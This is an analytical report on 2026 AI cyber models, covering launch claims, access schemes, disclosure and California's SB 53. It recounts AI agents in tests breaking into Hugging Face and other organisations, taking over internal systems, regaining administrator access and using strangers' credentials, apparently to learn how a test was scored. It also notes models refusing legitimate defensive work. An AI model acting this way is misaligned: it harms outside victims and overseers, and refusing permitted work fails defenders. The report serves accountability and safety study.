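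The security company Dragos tested Daybreak Red models on a mock power plant. It reported two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that cut off equipment when something goes wrong. OpenAI refined its safeguards as a result of this outside testing. But it also announced a partnership with Dragos and quoted Dragos's chief AI officer at the launch. The flaws deserve to be taken seriously, but the enthusiasm about them comes from OpenAI's partner.

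| Claim at the launch | Who produced the figure | What outsiders had confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 81 serious Firefox flaws | OpenAI | Mozilla rated their severity and began to release fixes |
| Exploits for 948 Linux flaws | OpenAI | Others had repaired or publicly reported many of the flaws, but nobody outside had confirmed the total |
| Two flaws in power plant software | Dragos, a partner | Dragos reported them itself |
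| 48.5% on ExploitGym | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Out-of-scope behaviour in 0.07% of test runs | OpenAI | Nothing |
| Critical rating | OpenAI | Nothing specific to this model |

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* noted that independent verification was limited. Other coverage overstated how complete the results were. OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical Linux findings with proposed repairs and was still working on others, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, said that OpenAI had reported all the flaws to their owners, who had patched them. The agents had reproduced only 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, but the headline of ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* referred to thousands.

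### A "major leap" and a Critical rating

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber as "a major leap in security research", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI also presented this gain of 16.4 percentage points as a 51% relative improvement. But Astra, released two months before GPT-6 Cyber, had scored 42.4%, so the gain over Astra was only about six points if OpenAI ran the test in the same way each time. OpenAI's system also produced exploits for 166 Linux flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and for 948 with the new model, but readers need to know how much OpenAI spent on the July run to judge how much of the rise came from the model.

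On another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Blue access completed none because it refused them all. A defender who needs the work done may not care why a model fails, but Astra's score doesn't measure what it could do if it did not refuse.

The Critical rating doesn't show a leap either. It is a rise from High, as several reports described it, only in comparison with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra was already rated Critical, and GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with more security training and fewer refusals, so a lower rating would have been surprising. Customers will take both the rating and the phrase "major leap" to mean that the model is powerful, but only the rating commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards.

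The clearest progress OpenAI claimed was in keeping the model to permitted targets. On the honeypot version of ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the forbidden system in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The rate fell to zero with OpenAI's safety instructions for the product. A rate of 0.07% would still mean about 70 attacks in 100,000 similar runs, but it is a large improvement on this test.

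That figure may not hold in other settings. Astra also scored zero on OpenAI's honeypot test, yet it attacked simulated open-source projects in 29.2% of runs when UK AISI tested it. The Vanguard USA, again citing CyberScoop, reported that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face breach, the incident that inspired OpenAI's honeypot test. If the simulation resembled the test, training may have improved the model's behavior on the test more than its behavior elsewhere. Repeating UK AISI's test on GPT-6 Cyber would give better evidence of how it behaves in other settings.

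### Government testers and the GPT-5.6 Sol preview

Government testers sometimes get access to more than the model. Under agreements with the US government's CAISI and with UK AISI, Anthropic gave both bodies several early versions of the filters it uses to stop jailbreaks. The testers found weaknesses in the filters before and after Anthropic released the models they protected, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. Such access can make a product safer even if the testers never publish an opinion of it.

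Developers can use government testers' published results in their advertising. On its page for Daybreak, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. In May, UK AISI had reported three successes in ten for GPT-5.5. The difference may come from separate sets of runs, but the lower figure makes Sol's improvement look slightly larger. The simulated network has no defenders, so the score is a poor guide to attacks on real companies.

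Testing can also cause harm. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed the public internet while UK AISI and Irregular were testing them with reduced safeguards. UK AISI, which published its own account, had turned on internet access to make its tests more realistic, whereas Irregular had meant to keep its tests offline. Independent testers need strong containment as much as customers do, and perhaps more, because they often use the version of a model with the fewest safeguards.

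OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its wider release in July. It called Sol "our most capable model yet for cybersecurity" and said it rivalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI was more restrained in the system card, where it rated Sol High and said the model could find flaws and parts of exploits but had failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself.

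OpenAI reportedly limited the preview at the US government's request, but this is unconfirmed without a statement from either of them. CyberMaterial reported that OpenAI was talking to the government in June about GPT-5.5-Cyber and future releases, which does not show that the government asked for the limit. A company that follows an official request deserves less credit for restraint than one that delays a release by choice. If officials did make a request, the public would also need to know whether they asked for a smaller group, a later date or further tests.

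### The case against selective access

Selective access protects some people better than others. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named members, and if it used Mythos Preview to repair its own payment software, customers of other banks gained nothing. Any repairs the Linux Foundation made to Linux with the model helped everyone who installed them. Anthropic can reasonably reply that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on, though this does not apply to repairs to private code. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was before slower organisations have installed it.

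Money and nationality can also keep defenders out. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme that will subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. But applicants must still pass vetting. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for its top tier with the US government, so a power company in another country may need Washington's cooperation to get access. Anthropic says it is working to make more organisations eligible, including outside the United States. In April it also suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run large security projects of this kind, but in October Anthropic was still running its scheme itself.

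Each additional user also increases the risk of unauthorised access. People without permission reportedly gained access to Mythos. Without confirmed details, we can't tell whether the scheme had a basic weakness, but some failures are likely in any group of this size. If 50 organisations each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of an account in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). The developers have responded with stricter login rules. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September. By default, its API accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from approved networks. Anthropic is phasing out API keys for its Defense tier because anyone who copies such a key can use it. These measures protect better against stolen passwords than against dishonest employees.

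Partners can gain commercially too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were members of Glasswing, sell protection to companies outside it. Fame Systems (2026), a German IT company, reported that OpenAI's partners, including Cisco, IBM and Accenture, can build its cyber models into their own products and client projects. A smaller competitor without access may lose customers even if its product is just as good. Anthropic's October rules limit this advantage. Members may use the models on their own systems but need separate approval to use them for clients, and Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications to build them into products. These limits can also hurt small companies without security staff, which may be able to get protection only by buying a product.

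Developers also have a commercial interest in restricting access, though this doesn't make their safety reason false. A small group of prestigious early users can attract other customers. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, and Shao describes security as an important part of the company's plan to sell more to businesses.

### How long a head start lasts

The Russian technology site iXBT reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company planned to release Mythos in February 2026 and delayed wider access by four months to build safeguards against misuse (*Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*). The dates are plausible, because Claude Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June. The model's cost and Anthropic's limited computing power may also have contributed to the delay.

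Amodei also worried about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. He feared that the new model would inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards, though he did not see distillation as a serious commercial threat to Anthropic. The safety risk is a good argument for keeping the group of users small and monitoring their use, because a developer can't withdraw a copy that someone else has made.

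Delaying a model's general release helps defenders more if rivals are far behind. Anthropic estimated in April that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. Less than a month later, Axios reported that GPT-5.5 already cast doubt on that estimate. Anthropic's partners still had a lead because their version of Mythos Preview was stronger than the one GPT-5.5 had matched, but defenders who had planned on at least six months probably had less time than that.

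OpenAI's restrictions gave defenders some of that time back, because the public version of GPT-5.5 also had strict safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are a harder problem. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. They are right that refusals slow defenders without slowing those attackers. But their argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models can already do. For attacks that only the best restricted models can carry out, looser access would help defenders sooner, but it would also give attackers who got through the vetting an ability that open-weight models don't yet offer.

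## Disclosure about models still inside the company

Vetting and filters limit what customers can do with a model, so they don't reduce the risk from a model used only inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a model it had never mentioned in public. OpenAI had published no system card or warning for this model because it did not plan to release the model.

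A model tested with its safeguards turned off can be more dangerous than it would be as a product. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI estimated that using ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. The public has learned about the risks of unreleased models mainly from incident reports, Anthropic's regular risk reports and the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale.

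### Who learned what about the Hugging Face intrusion

The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model the system had used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, and did not mention that the attack might have come from an AI developer's own test. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

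| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training communicate without permission and reach the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a cyber test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it | Security staff at OpenAI |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and shut it down; cyber tests resume on 7 July | OpenAI, and from 6 July the maker of the affected software |
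| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, finds the connection and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public |

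OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. But Forlini reported that OpenAI learned of the attack only about a week after it happened. OpenAI had also missed earlier signs, and the staff who handled the July shutdown did not know what the other team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these failures, and OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

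OpenAI's investigation also found that agents had used strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Still, if it had noticed the credential use at the time, it could have warned Hugging Face at least six weeks before the break-in.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in and then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI itself had caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to the less flattering account in the August report, the alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own network, and staff at first saw no link to Hugging Face. They made the connection partly because credentials they found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

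Hugging Face knew much less than OpenAI, but its disclosure was more useful to defenders. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. It also reported that commercial models had refused to analyse records of the attack, and advised other companies to have ready a capable model that they could run themselves. A security team could act on either piece of advice that day without knowing who the attacker was.

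### "Pre-release model" or "research prototype"

On 21 July, OpenAI described the unnamed model as "an even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part. This suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI called it an internal research prototype that was "never intended for public release", and said it had deactivated the model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is the most helpful description for judging whether other companies could soon build something similar. OpenAI expects many of them to do so, including developers of open models.

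OpenAI also said on 28 July that no model planned for an upcoming release had been involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". That statement covered only the Hugging Face incident. The August report disclosed that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stressed that this model's later training differed from Astra's, which matters because that stage shapes much of a model's behaviour. Both statements can be true, but outsiders did not know about the attack on OpenAI's systems for four weeks.

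Pressure for more detail had begun almost immediately. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding a fuller explanation, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report 33 days later. The company had some reason to wait, because its investigation was still finding other outside accounts that the agents had used.

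### What METR could and could not check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they set out the terms:

- OpenAI chose the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work.
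- METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.
- The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

The researchers also admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about the text. They stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but their tone is probably gentler than it would be if they didn't need to be invited back.

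Even under these terms, METR and Redwood corrected the public account. OpenAI had said in July that its models attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a test. METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Securing the answers would not have removed that aim, which matters for anyone preparing for similar incidents. The two organizations also established that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

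The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, the warning signs from May or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. On those points the public has to rely on OpenAI's account and any checks by CrowdStrike and other advisers that OpenAI brought in. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require access to all the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data. METR also sees a use for narrower early investigations, which can give the public the basic facts sooner.

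### Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July

OpenAI's statement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests with Irregular. Two of the models had public names, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and the third was an "internal research test model". Anthropic had told all three that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular.

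| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | April to July |
| Who noticed first | The victim | Anthropic |
| What led the developer to it | An alert about later activity on its own network | OpenAI's statement |
| Developer identifies the incident | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer tells the victims | 20 July | 27 July, although it could not yet reach one of them |
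| Developer tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Anthropic called its review "proactive", which is fair in that the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything and might never have found out otherwise. But Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's announcement, about three months after the earliest incident. It then waited from Friday to Monday to notify the victims and did not explain the delay, which was long for an organisation whose passwords a model had copied.

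Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. Few pre-release statements include a denominator like this. The rate doesn't measure harm, though, since a single run affected 15 outside systems. Readers also need to know which tests the total covers. Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask for more information (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, also from Casar's office, they complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. They asked which models, dates and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

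Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that everything around them was simulated. This explains much of what happened, but not all of Opus 4.7's behaviour, since that model identified the target as real in all four of its runs and continued each time. Anthropic noted that its newest model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. It warned against reading much into this, because the three models faced different situations and nobody had designed a fair comparison.

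### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, unlike incident reports, which developers write only after something has gone wrong. The risk reports include models that Anthropic may never release. The second report, dated 14 August and 186 pages long, describes two such models. Thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, which quotes the document, describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

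SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Without the risk report, outsiders would probably not have known that a model stronger than Mythos 5 was doing much of this work.

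Anthropic called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but said it was not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Readers learn more from this than from the March statement that Mythos was "the most capable we've built to date". Suppose Opus 4.6 scored 40, Mythos Preview 70 and Mythos 5 75 on a scale with no upper limit. If Anthropic had said only that Model 2 was its most capable model, readers would know only that it scored above 75. Because Anthropic also ruled out another 30-point jump, readers could infer that it scored below 105, and the word "somewhat" suggests a score near the bottom of that range.

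The comparison is useful because Anthropic had published test results for the earlier models, though a score would have made it more useful. It concerns Anthropic's internal work rather than hacking, so a security manager could not conclude from it that Model 2 was only slightly more dangerous than Mythos 5.

In September, Anthropic again used a superlative, writing in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that they had the strongest overall cyber capabilities "of any model we have released". This wording covers only released models, so it leaves out Model 2. Readers could not tell from this sentence whether Anthropic was using a stronger hacking model internally.

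### From "very low" to "low"

In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the summer's break-ins affected this rating instead. In the September system card, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents, and it had not measured an increase in the risk.

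Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a developer was confident that the chance of a disaster was 0.5%. After an unexpected incident, it still thinks 0.5% is most likely right, but sees a one in four chance that the true figure is 3%. Its overall estimate is now

0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 3% ≈ 1.1%,

which is more than double the old one, although its best guess has not changed. If Anthropic had published even rough numbers, readers could have seen how much the incidents had changed its view. They cannot get this from the words "very low" and "low".

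The labels are also easy to confuse. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", which showed the direction of change. In June, it gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card and "very low" in a later section. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, about seven weeks before it actually raised the rating to "low".

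Most coverage focused on Model 2 and the raised rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious finding was an 11-month gap in the company's biological safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, counted this as a second worsened rating out of four, because Anthropic revised its earlier assessment after discovering the gap. Even a long, frank report can leave readers with an incomplete picture if most of them see only what reporters choose from it.

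### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US financial regulator in June. Anthropic (2026) announced the submission in a brief notice that cited the relevant securities rule and made no claims about its models. The public version of the prospectus followed in October. According to NDTV's syndicated news report *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, it devoted about 94 pages to risks, more than the confidential version had.

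Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a new frontier model. The delay lasted more than a month and gave the company time to improve its protection against theft of the model's weights. The article's headline uses the word "halts", which is misleading because the delay was in the past. The stated reason for the delay was the danger that people would steal the model, but the article reports it alongside Anthropic's security incidents, which could suggest that the model had misbehaved.

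The prospectus also covered four models that had reached outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had reported three in July. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, so the four are most likely the original three plus that one. This fits NDTV's article, which, like the July account, describes an outside testing partner, an internet connection left on by mistake and instructions saying the models had no web access.

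The article calls the failures "previously undisclosed", which cannot be true of all four if they include the July incidents. It also describes a model that gained administrator access to an outside system, changed its settings and saw an individual's personal data. None of the three incidents in the July post matches this, so it is probably the September incident. The article says the models "escaped", which gives a different impression from Anthropic's July post, where the company said none had deliberately tried to get out. If all four were new, the total would be at least seven, but the similarities make that unlikely.

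Legal liability helps explain why a prospectus reads differently from a blog post. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration documents contain a false statement about an important fact or leave out one they needed. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of, which is one reason for the 94 pages. A company can also mislead investors by writing that something "could" happen when it already has, so it has a strong incentive to disclose actual events such as the training delay.

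The company's listing of a risk is little evidence of how likely that risk is, because adding one has almost no downside for the company. A statement in the same document that something happened is better evidence than it would be in a press release, because the company may have to pay damages if the statement is wrong.

Liability also shifts disclosure towards the risks to the company itself. In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that better controls could overcome the problem, but its prospectus warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly recommended treating "rogue AI" as an operational risk that could lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation. That is a reasonable way to value a company but of little help to the organisations a model might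 attack. The prospectus did not name the outside parties that the four models had reached.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay affecting release and internal use, which Anthropic might extend in January. In the passages Johnson quotes, he wrote that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. He added that it had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. He did not say in these passages that Anthropic had stopped training any models.

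In the same essay, Amodei argued for government powers to block the training and release of new models across the industry until developers have suitable safeguards. He said he was more enthusiastic about such pauses than about limits on computing power. Anthropic had also held back some of its own training earlier in the year, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) described a "temporary halt in AI training" after the summer's incidents.

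| What Anthropic held back | When the public learned of it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | 30 July | Models might have reached the internet |
| Some higher-risk training environments | By 1 September | The incidents during cyber tests |
| The start of pre-training for a new model | October | Protecting the weights from theft |
| General release of new frontier models | 30 November | Filters against misuse were not good enough |
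| Full internal use of a frontier model | 30 November | More testing, monitoring and controls |

The two delays in November address different dangers. Better misuse filters protect the public from customers who would use the model to cause harm, while limits on internal use reduce the chance that the model itself will attack something, as OpenAI's prototype did. Johnson treats both delays as applying to the same model, although Amodei's quoted words don't make clear whether they do. It is also unclear how many employees could still use the restricted model, or for what, and heavy use by a few hundred engineers could expose important systems.

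Outsiders will see if Anthropic breaks its promise not to release a model, because the model will go on sale, but they cannot see who is using it inside the company. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, so their staff may be able to check. Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones, but outsiders could not tell from a product launch whether it had waited.

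## What the law requires before release, and what proposals would add

Anthropic could choose what to include in the essay announcing its November 2026 delays, but developers have less freedom with some other documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model, but not to warn the public any earlier. OpenAI went beyond the law's publication rules when it said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

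### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

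A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer chooses its own thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects the weights of unreleased models and manages the risks of using models internally. The duty to comply makes previously voluntary promises legally binding, but only if they are in the framework that the law covers. Anthropic, for example, addresses its SB 53 duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

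The developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new model or a substantially modified one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require individual test scores, the number of attempts or test conditions, so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have complied with much shorter documents than the ones they published for Claude Mythos Preview and Astra.

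| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed every year; important changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Transparency report | The public | At or before deployment |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
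| Critical safety incidents | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

The public learns little about models that companies use only internally. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed assessments of internal use from SB 53's public disclosure requirements. The state receives summaries instead, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised information about incidents each year, but the law requires no similar report on internal use. SB 53's reporting rules therefore did not require Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2, the unreleased model that its staff were using heavily in August.

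Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. OpenAI could probably cite public safety to withhold the name of the browser that Astra broke into. But a developer that writes a vague summary from the start arguably doesn't have to explain what it left out, because it hasn't redacted anything.

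### Misleading statements and penalties

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. It could cover a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to formal reports. It applies to exaggerating a risk as well as hiding one.

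A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Altman overstated OpenAI's finding when he wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high'", but he would have a strong defense under this exemption. OpenAI's High threshold is also not the same as a catastrophic risk under the law.

One objection to the ban is that it encourages silence, because a company can be fined for a misleading warning but can usually avoid that risk by giving no warning. The good-faith exemption addresses much of this objection, though a cautious lawyer might still advise an executive to say less. Companies must also publish a report when they deploy a model, which limits how long they can stay silent about models they sell, but not about models they don't release.

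Legislators added the exemption late in the process and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that made a misleading statement would break the law but not face this fine.

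### When a cyber risk counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

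The condition about human oversight excludes much of the danger that developers have warned about. If a criminal chose the targets and supervised the attacks, the cyberattack category would not apply, however large the loss. Even if a model acted alone, the damage might not reach the limit. Suppose it broke into ten thousand online shops that run the same flawed software. If each shop lost $60,000, the total would be $600 million, which is below the limit. If each lost $150,000, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a court would still have to decide whether ten thousand break-ins are a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

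The cases differ under this definition:

- For GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody had shown that the model could automate an attack on a hardened target, so a billion-dollar attack by the model alone was a remote prospect.
- Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks by itself. The greater danger was that skilled attackers would use its exploits, and SB 53's cyberattack category mostly leaves that out.
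- Astra is the clearest case. It broke into a hardened browser without human ideas, and one of OpenAI's own scenarios was a break-in to the financial system that costs billions.

The definition covers risks from storing a model as well as from deploying it. If someone could steal the weights and get the model to answer dangerous requests, the developer can't dismiss the risk just because its public product refuses them.

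The law sets a higher threshold for incidents that have already happened. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The attack on Hugging Face apparently met neither condition. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did get around its controls, so one could argue that this provision applies, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover the attack.

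Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had earlier proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Wiener called the gap a mistake, according to Pho's article. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lower threshold for reporting incidents would help outsiders more than a larger fine, because a fine doesn't apply to incidents that developers don't have to report.

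### Whether early access counts as deployment

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The release doesn't have to be public, reach a minimum number of users or involve payment. Access doesn't count as deployment if the third party's primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

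| Case | Probably deployment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI or Irregular tests a model | No | They are evaluating it |
| Project Glasswing partners search their own code with Mythos Preview | Yes | They are using it for their own work |
| A customer tries a model to decide whether to buy it | Unclear | The customer is evaluating it, but perhaps also using it |
| OpenAI's staff test the prototype that attacked Hugging Face | No | No third party had access |

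On this reading, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report on Mythos Preview by the time its partners began using the model for defensive work, even though it had no plans for a general release. It published the system card the day it announced Project Glasswing, but many partners had already used the model for several weeks. The exception applies if they were mainly evaluating the model during that time, but the report may have been late if they were already repairing their own products with it. Anthropic has not said enough about those weeks for outsiders to tell which they were doing.

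It is also unclear whether a specialised version of a model needs its own report. The law requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides what counts. OpenAI gave some Daybreak customers GPT-5.6-Cyber before it had published a system card for that version. Anyone worried about misuse would consider a version that answers 95% of advanced hacking requests instead of 1.5% substantially different, but OpenAI could argue that the underlying model had changed little.

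### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework and therefore the law, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). The group said OpenAI appeared not to have implemented the safeguards against model misbehaviour that the framework requires at the High level.

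OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. As in the system card, it said the requirement's wording was ambiguous and interpreted it as applying only to models with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

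The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. SB 53 supports the Midas Project's point about timing. The law lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have used that procedure instead of explaining its intended meaning in a system card.

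OpenAI also applied two standards of proof to the same model. It took precautions for cyber ability because it could not rule out that the model was High, but it left out precautions for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated that ability. With only indirect tests available, the first standard would have been safer for both. OpenAI's interpretation may still be what it originally meant, and a court might find that it acted reasonably. But the company had said only months earlier that its models' ability to work for long periods was a main reason for their higher hacking scores, so it had reason to take the question of autonomy seriously.

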